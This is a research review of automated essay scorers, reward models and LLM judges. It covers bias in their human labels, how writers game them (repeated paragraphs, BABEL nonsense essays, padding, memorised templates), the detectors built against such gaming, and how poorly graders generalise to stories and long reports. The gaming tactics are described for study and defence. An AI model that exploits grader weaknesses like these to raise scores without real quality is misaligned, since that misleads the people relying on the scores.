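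However, differences in human scores between groups don't prove that the raters are biased. The raters of the ASAP 2.0 essays had anti-bias training, yet Asian and Pacific Islander students scored slightly higher than Black students. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that this may partly reflect real inequalities in American schooling. If so, a scorer that removed the difference would hide a gap in teaching instead of correcting unfair marks.

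A scorer can also widen the differences between groups in the human scores it is trained on. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, found that a language model did this slightly. If those differences are partly due to bias, the model adds to that bias.

The human scores for mainland China may also be inaccurate. They varied less than those for any other group in the GRE study, with a standard deviation of 0.58 against 0.72 or more elsewhere. The essays may have been that similar, or raters may have capped the score of any essay with serious errors, which would bunch the scores together and could hide real differences in argument. Ramineni and Williamson found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced the raters. Researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as the same students' later coursework, to find out whether the human or automated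 scores are more accurate.

### When few kinds of people choose the preferred answers

Reward models and LLM judges have a similar problem with their human labels, since different annotators might have preferred different answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

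That doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because two pairs from the same pool would sometimes disagree too. If everyone independently chose the more popular answer 82% of the time, about 9% of such comparisons would still have opposite winners. Comparing crowdworkers with other crowdworkers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of pool.

Jha's results for LLM judges are better evidence of a systematic difference. On comparisons where swapping the order of the answers didn't change the model's verdict, three open-weight models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all comparisons, the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the models it could be due to chance. A developer who reports how often a judge agrees with people should therefore specify who those people were.

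The experts' and crowdworkers' comparisons produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in the data, but that was partly luck. Two of the chatbots had win rates only 0.8 percentage points apart, and when Jha resampled the comparisons, the two groups' rankings differed 28% of the time. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots the rankings would differ 86% of the time.

Reward models can also be less accurate for some users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to translate 1,843 comparisons from a standard benchmark into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model had correctly scored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN above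 an answer that gave it, but after the translation it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

All 17 models gave higher rewards to the original answers in mainstream English than to versions a program had rewritten in African American Language. The program's awkward phrasing may account for some of this preference. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. But that test was unusual because the models scored each text without a question for it to answer.

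Mire and colleagues couldn't trace the drop in accuracy to the annotators, since developers rarely publish much about who labels their data. Annotators' backgrounds also seem to matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographic details helped predict how people rated toxic comments and conversations between doctors and patients, but were of little use for predicting safety ratings. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 550 raters made similar choices across nationalities, ages and genders, but most of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so people elsewhere might have chosen differently.

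## Can writers raise their scores without writing better?

Essays can also differ from the ones a grader was trained on because their writers are trying to suit the grader. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality the score should measure. Researchers can learn little about gaming from ordinary accuracy figures, because most test essays are by people who were trying to write well. So to study it, they have to write gamed essays themselves or find them among real exam answers.

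### Experts try to fool e-rater

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, it invited people to try to fool the program (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). The 27 participants included students, professors of linguistics and ETS specialists in writing assessment. They read a description of e-rater, including the cue words it used. The researchers asked them to write two essays on each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. The participants submitted 63 essays.

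Two trained readers also scored every essay. They knew the study's general purpose but not what each writer was trying to do.

| | Reader and reader | E-rater and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found that a later version of e-rater correlated with a human rater at 0.76 to 0.80 on ordinary GRE essays. Such high agreement doesn't guarantee much agreement on essays written to exploit the scorer.

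It was much easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. The writers expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 did, eight of them by two points or more on a six-point scale. They expected 24 to score too low, but only 10 did.

Powers and colleagues found the largest gaps where writers had repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a few words changed and the sentences reordered. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic, as long as they contained relevant words and complex sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by NCTE, an American association of English teachers, the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. A subtle transition may contain no cue word for the program to count.

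Candidates wouldn't normally have a description of the scoring method, so these results don't show how common such essays would be in an exam. But some of the tactics needed no skill. ETS later made e-rater flag essays with repeated text and send them to human raters, as Powers and colleagues note in a 2014 summary.

### Top marks for nonsense

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay. They built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. They designed it largely around the features in ETS's published description of e-rater, so its essays are full of long, rare words and standard transitions. One that got the top score contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

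Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice service for the GRE, half for each of the exam's two tasks. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. BABEL's essays were normally about 500 words, so Perelman made the longer ones by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

A stricter length limit would have excluded the longest BABEL essays, but also good essays. ETS had set e-rater's limit at 800 words. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) found that among GRE essays of between 800 and 1,000 words, 35% of those on the issue task and 74% of those on the argument task had the top score. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

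### Why rarer words gained little

An ETS experiment from the same year seems to contradict the BABEL result. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) used a program to replace up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer ones, imitating a student who memorises impressive synonyms. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score.

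The two results are compatible because the changes differ so much in size. Replacing 5% of the words in a 200-word essay changes only ten words. If each replacement is three letters longer, the average word length rises by just 0.15 letters. E-rater's measure of word rarity is apparently a median, which barely changes when one word in twenty is replaced. BABEL uses rare words throughout, and also adds length, transitions and sentences with few errors that e-rater can detect.

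Bejar and colleagues measured how much an essay gained over its earlier score, whereas Perelman compared scores with what nonsense deserves. If an essay deserves a 1 and gets a 5, the scorer has failed seriously, even if no single trick raises the score much. Learning ten rare words probably won't raise a student's score, but we can't infer from that how much several tactics together could raise it.

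### Measuring what a tactic is worth

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to find out. The researcher takes real answers, alters all of them in the same way, and scores them again. An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, defines the average gain, or lift:

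lift = (1/N) × Σ [Score(s(R_i)) − Score(R_i)]

R_i is one of N answers and s(R_i) is the same answer after the alteration. If three answers score 2, 3 and 3 before the alteration and 3, 3 and 4 after it, the lift is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The method needs no new human scores, as long as the alteration can't make an answer better.

Higgins and colleagues tested three scoring programs on ten prompts. They repeated each answer once or twice, added 15 or 30 words from the prompt, added up to 30 general academic words, and combined these changes. Repeating the answer twice raised the weakest program's average score by only 0.18 points, but the most effective combination raised it by more than a point on four of the ten prompts. All three programs gave some extra credit for random words from the prompt.

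Picking the best of many combinations exaggerates what a student could gain by guessing, but it gives a fairer estimate for a coaching company, which could try combinations on a practice service and teach the one that worked. Higgins and Heilman also noted that nobody can estimate a program's weakness from its design alone, so each program has to be tested.

### Catching BABEL

Cahill and colleagues at ETS generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none triggered its existing warnings for unusual essays. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but scores on the other two changed little.

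The researchers then trained a separate program to recognise BABEL essays from e-rater's features. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, about half of them by real candidates. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to look for false alarms. The paper's text reports 76 false alarms and its table adds up to 90, about one in 5,000 either way. Nearly all the flagged essays already had the lowest human score or no score.

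The detector works so well because the BABEL essays and the real ones didn't overlap on e-rater's measure of word rarity. E-rater had given credit for BABEL's unusual vocabulary because its formula adds up feature values without checking whether they are plausible.

Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still memorise long words and pad their sentences, and the unchanged scoring rule rewards both. This seems to be a valid criticism of the detector, which recognises one program's vocabulary and does nothing about an essay that is only slightly padded. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify, although they doubt such essays would fool e-rater as successfully.

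They also tried a more direct test for nonsense, which uses embeddings to measure how related in meaning an essay's content words are, averaged over all pairs. On an English test's opinion task, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093. On the same test's summary task, real essays averaged only 0.103 and BABEL essays again averaged 0.093.

This makes it hard to use one threshold for both tasks. If the values follow a normal distribution, flagging everything below 0.100 would catch about 99% of the BABEL essays on either task, but it would also flag about 2% of the genuine opinion essays and about 39% of the genuine summaries. So a detector for gaming, like a scorer, can fail on a new genre.

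### Neural scorers

Neural networks didn't solve the problem. *Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five automated scorers, four of them neural, on altered ASAP essays. The alterations changed up to a quarter of each essay by adding song lyrics, political speeches, false statements or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, shuffling the sentences, or damaging the grammar. On a ten-point scale, people scored the altered essays about three or four points lower. The automated scores fell by two points at most, and in some tests they rose by up to a point. Adding unrelated content raised the automated scores on average.

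*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) also reports the opposite fault, in which some small changes to an essay moved its score a lot. The same scorer can have both faults. If its scores depend heavily on certain words, adding a verse of a song may not affect the score, but changing one of those words will.

Programs that mark short factual answers had similar trouble. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* that these programs could mark irrelevant and nonsensical answers as correct, including the string of letters in the title.

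One remedy is to add gamed answers to the training data, marked as wrong. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tried this with a program that marks answers to medical questions, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis. It compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked and copies the mark of the closest match. The researchers simulated candidates who copied words from the question, summarised the case, or listed several diagnoses including the right one, which the exam's rules count as wrong. These are the percentages of gamed answers that the program marked correct:

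| Tactic | No special training | Trained on all three tactics | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Several diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The third column, which shows the results of training on only the other two tactics, matters most for tactics that nobody has thought of yet. This training helped a great deal against summaries and lists of diagnoses but not against copied words. The program stayed as accurate as before on real answers. GPT-4, which had no special training, did best against lists of diagnoses and worst against copied words, though the researchers gave it only 100 answers for each tactic.

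### Padding an answer for a language model

The evidence on newer graders is mixed. Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that attaching a second copy of an essay to the original changed a transformer-based scorer's average score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite this result as a case of duplication raising scores, but they found the opposite with their own grader.

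Their grader marks short answers about workplace and study situations, for example how two students leading a project could have worked better with their group. Language models from the GPT-5 family look for particular behaviours in the answer, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and a regression turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers:

| Change | Average words | Average score |
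|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| State which skill the question tests | 62 | 3.09 |
| Retell the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| Submit it for another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Submit it for a question on another skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Retelling the scenario made the answers 77% longer but didn't raise their scores. This is an improvement on a scorer that relies on word counts. The design may explain it, since repeating a sentence doesn't add any behaviour for the language model to find. Spelling errors also made little difference until the researchers had randomly altered about a third of all the characters.

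When Walsh and Ivan added the stock sentence, scores rose slightly, by an average of 0.17 points. The spread of scores also narrowed, so weak answers may have gained more than the average. An answer to the wrong question lost much less when both questions tested the same skill, so a candidate who memorised a good general answer about collaboration might get some credit for it on a question it doesn't address.

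Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs this test, and they examined only one grader. That grader's task was also easier than essay scoring, because the company had decided not to count vocabulary, spelling or organisation. An essay scorer has to reward good vocabulary and full development, so it can't ignore them to avoid rewarding imitations.

### What coached candidates do

ETS researchers have long argued that candidates are unlikely to write like BABEL, and that human raters can catch what the software misses. They are right about the first point, since most people can't invent 1,000 words of grammatical nonsense under time pressure. Someone who can fill a page with varied, correct sentences also probably has some of the skills the exam tests.

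One teacher or company can also work out what earns marks and teach the tactic to thousands of candidates. Perelman cites a case from 1983 in which readers at Brooklyn College found a batch of placement essays that used the same connecting words ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. ETS researchers later suspected that GRE essays from mainland China contained memorised passages, which would be another example.

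The best evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from the Pearson Test of English, which people take for jobs, university places and residence permits. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe a market in templates, which are memorised essays with gaps for the topic. The opening of one they found online contains the phrase "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. Test-preparation companies and social media influencers promote templates as a sure way to a high score. A template suits almost any opinion question, so candidates don't need to memorise an essay for each one.

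Human raters don't catch templates reliably. The first time raters see one, they often give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and they recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times. When two raters judged whether each of 4,000 answers used a template, they agreed on 77%, with a kappa of only 0.45.

Samant and colleagues built a detector that compares each essay with the prompt and a list of known templates, allowing for small changes in wording. It then counts the words that match neither, which are presumably the candidate's own. They set a high threshold for flagging an essay, to avoid accusing honest candidates. In a test on 106 essays, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates (58%) and flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 essays to go on, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. Some of the missed essays used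 templates that weren't on the list.

After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. The researchers suspected that candidates had switched to new templates, and they confirmed this from recent essays and social media posts. Detections jumped after each update, then fell again as word spread that the "algorithm" had changed. Pearson removed the percentages from its published chart, so the share of candidates who use templates isn't public.

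This is strong evidence that gaming is a problem outside the laboratory too, although it doesn't show how many points a template added. Perelman adds that coaching helps candidates who can pay for it. Many templates are free online, but a new one that the detector doesn't yet flag might be worth paying for.

How much a candidate can gain also depends on how the exam uses the machine's score. When ETS introduced e-rater on the GRE, the final score came only from human raters. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores if the two closely agreed. If they didn't, it was the average of two human scores. If "closely" still meant within half a point, as in the original design, fooling e-rater but not the human rater could add at most a quarter of a point, a limit that wouldn't apply to an exam scored only by machine.

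Exam boards can also make memorised text less useful. ETS introduced GRE prompts that ask a narrower question about the same topic, such as which unstated assumptions an argument depends on, partly to discourage general memorised answers. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found that e-rater agreed with human raters about as well on these prompts as on the old ones. But the test was for research and didn't count towards participants' scores, so they had little reason to game it.

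Pearson's detector seems to have changed the advice candidates get. Online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score, and tell candidates to address the topic, fill the template's gaps with more than single words, and check their grammar and spelling. Following this advice produces something closer to the writing the exam is supposed to measure. But the change took repeated updates to the detector and people to read the new essays. Candidates also change their tactics slowly compared with a training algorithm, which can test thousands of answers against a grader in a day.

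## How accurate are reward models and LLM judges on unfamiliar kinds of task?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy an essay scorer loses on a new prompt because they choose its training essays. This is harder with reward models, whose developers rarely publish much about their training data, and harder still with LLM judges, which may have been trained on almost any kind of text. Most of the evidence comes from creative writing, which probably made up little of the training data for general reward models. In most of these tests the grader picks the better of two texts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

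### A reward model trained on stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from a short idea and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one in each pair. The test set has 2,480 pairs posted since 2023, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs.

Upvotes also depend on how long a story has been online. Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winning story was posted later than the losing one, so it couldn't have won through longer exposure. They also required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the two counts to differ by at least 25%, and they removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time. Without the timing rule, a small reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy, even though it had many more training pairs.

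Among judges not trained on the story pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with Reddit's readers on 73% of the test pairs. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters agreed on only 58%, but a reward model built on a Llama of that size reached 78% after training on the story pairs. So small models can learn a lot about what these readers like.

What they learn doesn't carry over well. Fein and colleagues also ran their best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, which mostly contain edited drafts and text by language models:

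| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 67% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 54% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 48% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47% |

Over all 4,736 pairs, the accuracy is 52%, so the reward model lost nearly all its advantage over guessing. The better essay scorers, by contrast, kept most of their agreement with human raters on new ASAP prompts. But the writers and human judges changed along with the genre, and the writers were mostly language models instead of Reddit users.

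In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Crowdworkers then preferred its highest-ranked story to its lowest-ranked one 56% of the time. In the first version of *LitBench* (2025), Fein and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at the same task. They take the 56% as confirmation that the reward model generalises to new stories. The evidence is weak, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. However, the figure counts individual votes, so no grader could do much better if the crowdworkers often disagreed.

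### Eight genres in two languages

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build comparisons that depend only on taste. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers. Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories. One task was to write a poem about the broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each task, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task.

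Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. These are some of the results:

| Grader | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |
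| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
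| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3-high | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

On WritingPreferenceBench, the scalar reward models average 52.7% accuracy and the fourteen LLM judges 53.9%. The three generative reward models average 65% over both languages, about 12 percentage points above the scalar models. Ying and colleagues instead compare the first two figures with 81.8%, the best generative model's result in English, which makes the gap with the scalar models 29 points. The same comparison appears on the benchmark's project page. Another generative model with the same number of parameters as the best gets only 57% in English.

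The scalar average has problems too. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, whose results are weak evidence of how well general reward models judge writing. In English, AceMath's results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two such different models are unlikely to agree that closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out either row raises the scalar average only to about 53.5%. An error would matter more for the finding that larger models do no better, because Skywork-Gemma is the only large scalar model in the test.

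Many of the individual graders differ significantly from chance, although Ying and colleagues call the averages statistically indistinguishable from it. In English, with 1,200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so RM-Mistral and Doubao are far above chance. In Chinese, with 600 pairs, it is about 2 points, so o3-high is about four standard errors below chance, which means it tended to prefer the texts that the annotators liked less.

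### How much of the difference between genres is noise?

Ying and colleagues describe the differences between genres as catastrophic. AceMath, for example, gets 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. They also say that each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but their percentages suggest otherwise. All fourteen judges' results on Chinese poetry are multiples of 1/11, which points to 11 pairs. The same reasoning gives a count for every genre, and the counts add up to exactly 1,200 and 600:

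| Genre | English pairs | Average of 14 judges | Chinese pairs | Average of 14 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 62% | 107 | 46% |
| Promotional texts | 227 | 60% | 118 | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56% | 59 | 61% |
| Fiction | 321 | 53% | 172 | 66% |
| Humour | 205 | 49% | 109 | 45% |
| Poetry | 25 | 65% | 11 | 56% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32% | 11 | 62% |
| Role-playing | 29 | 50% | 13 | 47% |

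With 11 pairs, the standard error is 15 percentage points. AceMath scored 18.2% by getting two pairs right, and four more would have put it above 50%. If a judge were equally accurate in every genre, its eight Chinese results would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points by chance. The actual standard deviation averages 11 points across the judges, so most of the variation in Chinese could be noise. In English, chance would produce about 7 points and the actual figure is again about 11, so some of that variation is probably real.

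Results for genres with few test pairs can be misleading. Thirteen of the fourteen judges did worse than chance on English scripts, but they all judged the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual pairs would have affected every result. Thirteen of the fourteen did better than chance on Chinese scripts, so the English result may not reflect a general weakness in judging drama.

The result for Chinese promotional texts is harder to dismiss. All fourteen judges preferred the text that annotators had rejected in most of the 118 pairs, although most of the judges did well on English promotional texts. The judges may be wrong about what makes a good Chinese advertisement or speech, or the seven Chinese annotators may have applied an unusual standard. New readers would have to judge the same pairs to settle this.

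The benchmark also isolates taste less cleanly than its design suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). The average gap in quality between the two texts in a pair is 1.3 points in English and 1.4 in Chinese. In the scoring guide, a text that scores 3 is fit for publication, while one that scores 1 follows a rigid template and may be in the wrong language. Many pairs therefore probably differ in ordinary competence as well as style, which makes the low accuracy more surprising.

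### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested more recent judges on 263 of these pairs as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench. They showed every pair in both orders and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position twice. From their figures we can also work out each judge's accuracy on the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order:

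| Judge | Accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |

These judges did no better than the best of the earlier ones, but similar accuracy can have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer on most pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. Each of those pairs counts as half right, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. On the 100 pairs where it was consistent, it agreed with the annotators 72 times. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent on nearly all pairs and still often disagreed with the annotators, so the order of the texts explains little of its low accuracy.

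The 72% probably makes the judge look better than it is, since a judge is more likely to be consistent when one text is obviously better. The order of the texts may also have affected the earlier judges' verdicts, because Ying and colleagues don't report showing each pair in both orders. Stronger models have come out since, so the table doesn't show how well the best current judges perform.

### One judge, two groups of readers

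LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench both tested DeepSeek-R1. On LitBench, it agreed with Reddit's readers on 71% of story pairs. On WritingPreferenceBench, it agreed with the annotators on only 41% of English fiction pairs and 62% of Chinese ones. OpenAI's o4-mini got 70% on LitBench and 56% on the English fiction pairs. A judge's accuracy on stories evidently depends heavily on whose preferences it has to match and which stories it judges.

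This could be because the two groups of researchers built their pairs differently. For example, one group's pairs may have had larger gaps in quality. Suppose a judge's estimate of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The judge will pick the better text 69% of the time if the true gap is half a unit, and 93% of the time if it is one and a half units. The same judge will therefore score much higher on a benchmark that keeps only pairs with large gaps.

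That probably isn't the main reason here, because WritingPreferenceBench required a gap of a full point on a four-level scale, while a LitBench pair could be a story with 14 upvotes and one with 10. The stories themselves seem a likelier cause. People wrote the LitBench stories, which vary in quality in many ways that a judge might notice. Language models wrote all the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and the initial screen removed those with the most obvious faults.

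The labels and the judges' instructions also differ. A Reddit score combines the votes of many readers, who like a clever twist or a joke. A score in WritingPreferenceBench comes from a few annotators with a detailed guide, so one person's taste has more influence. Fein and colleagues used 500 training pairs to choose the best of several instructions for each family of judges. Some of those instructions asked the judge to predict Reddit upvotes. Ying and colleagues gave every judge the same instruction, to choose by creativity, style and emotional effect.

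A third benchmark, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tests whether graders can pick the best story in each of 1,133 sets of four, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o got 66%. But four other language models had first scored the stories, and people then checked the resulting rankings or replaced them where the models strongly disagreed. Labels made this way probably favour LLM judges, because language models tend to agree with one another.

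The existing scalar reward models got between 15% and 50%. WQRM, which had learned from edits that improve writing, got 24%, no better than guessing. The reverse happened with LitBench's reward model, which learned from stories and failed on edited drafts. Neither kind of training seems to teach a general sense of good writing. Xia and colleagues also found that the existing graders did worse when the best story was by a human, and suggest that these graders favour text by language models.

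### Do general benchmarks predict accuracy on stories?

A developer who needs to grade stories might choose a reward model that scores well on a general benchmark. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six public reward models on seven benchmarks, which allow a rough check of whether this works. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects subtle errors regardless of the answer's style. WQ-Arena is a set of writing comparisons, apparently the same 1,959 pairs as the LM Arena set on which the LitBench reward model scored 54%.

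| Reward model | RM-Bench | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRRM-14B | 82.7% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-14B | 81.1% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| CE-RM-4B | 79.5% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 66.9% | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 64.2% | 62.6% | 59.2% |
| UltraRM-13B | 57.2% | 69.8% | 59.1% |

UltraRM scores lowest of the six models on RM-Bench but highest on LitBench, while CE-RM does well on RM-Bench but scores lowest on both writing sets. CE-RM also beats UltraRM on RewardBench 2, another general benchmark, by 71% to 53%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between RM-Bench and LitBench is −0.14, which is close to zero. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the table doesn't support choosing a grader for stories by its general score.

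All six are less accurate on WQ-Arena than on LitBench. The reward model that Li and colleagues trained, partly on LitBench's training pairs, got 70% on LitBench and 65% on WQ-Arena, which was still better than any of the public models. Part of the LitBench reward model's fall from 78% on LitBench to 54% on WQ-Arena must therefore come from WQ-Arena being harder for every grader in the comparison, so the fall can't all be due to a failure to handle unfamiliar text.

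### Research reports and other long documents

The rest of LongJudgeBench covers research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The texts average more than 9,000 tokens, or several thousand words, whereas most older benchmarks for judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. For most tasks, Chen, Dong and colleagues turn the judges' scores and rankings into choices between pairs of texts. For the chains of reasoning, the judge only has to say whether the final answer is correct. These are the results when the judge gets no scoring guide or reference answer:

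| Task | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 47% | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| Research reports, full documents | 36% | 44% | 51% | 45% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 42% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 33% | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Medical reviews, depth of insight | 41% | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 71% | 60% | 62% | 58% |

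The judges' ranking, like the reward models', changes from task to task. GPT-5.2 is the best of the four judges at checking answers and the worst at every other task.

Chen, Dong and colleagues compare the results with a random baseline of 50%, but that baseline is too high for the research reports. The judge scores each report separately, and if it gives two reports the same score, the comparison counts as wrong unless the human scores are also tied. GPT-4o-mini, an older model in the same test, got only 35% of the full-document comparisons right. Yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores. That would be very odd for a judge worse than guessing, so GPT-4o-mini probably gave many reports the same score.

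The results for surveys and medical reviews rest on small samples. There are 41 survey topics, and the surveys for each topic came from the same four sources (human authors and three automatic systems). A judge that wrongly favors one system would repeat the error across topics. The medical set has 90 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so most of its results are statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

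Qwen3-Max gave high scores to two reports that largely missed what they were asked to cover. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, mostly covered the software's general commands and spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Human raters gave it 5.87 out of 10, and Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26. Another report was supposed to explain a recent communication method called Streamable HTTP but described an older one. Despite this error, Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while human raters gave it 5.37.

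The first report resembles the rambling essays that e-rater overrated. The second exposes a lack of knowledge in the judge, which can't tell that a report describes the wrong method if it doesn't know the right one, however well it judges organisation and style.

Length alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. In three of the six datasets, the four strongest judges generally became less accurate as texts got longer, but on creative writing some of them were more accurate on the longer pairs.

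### Lack of knowledge or difference in taste?

A grader may have low accuracy on a new kind of task because it lacks knowledge the task requires, or because people disagree about the answer. Training or better information can help when the grader lacks knowledge. When people disagree, even a perfect grader would have low accuracy, because the labels partly depend on who provided them.

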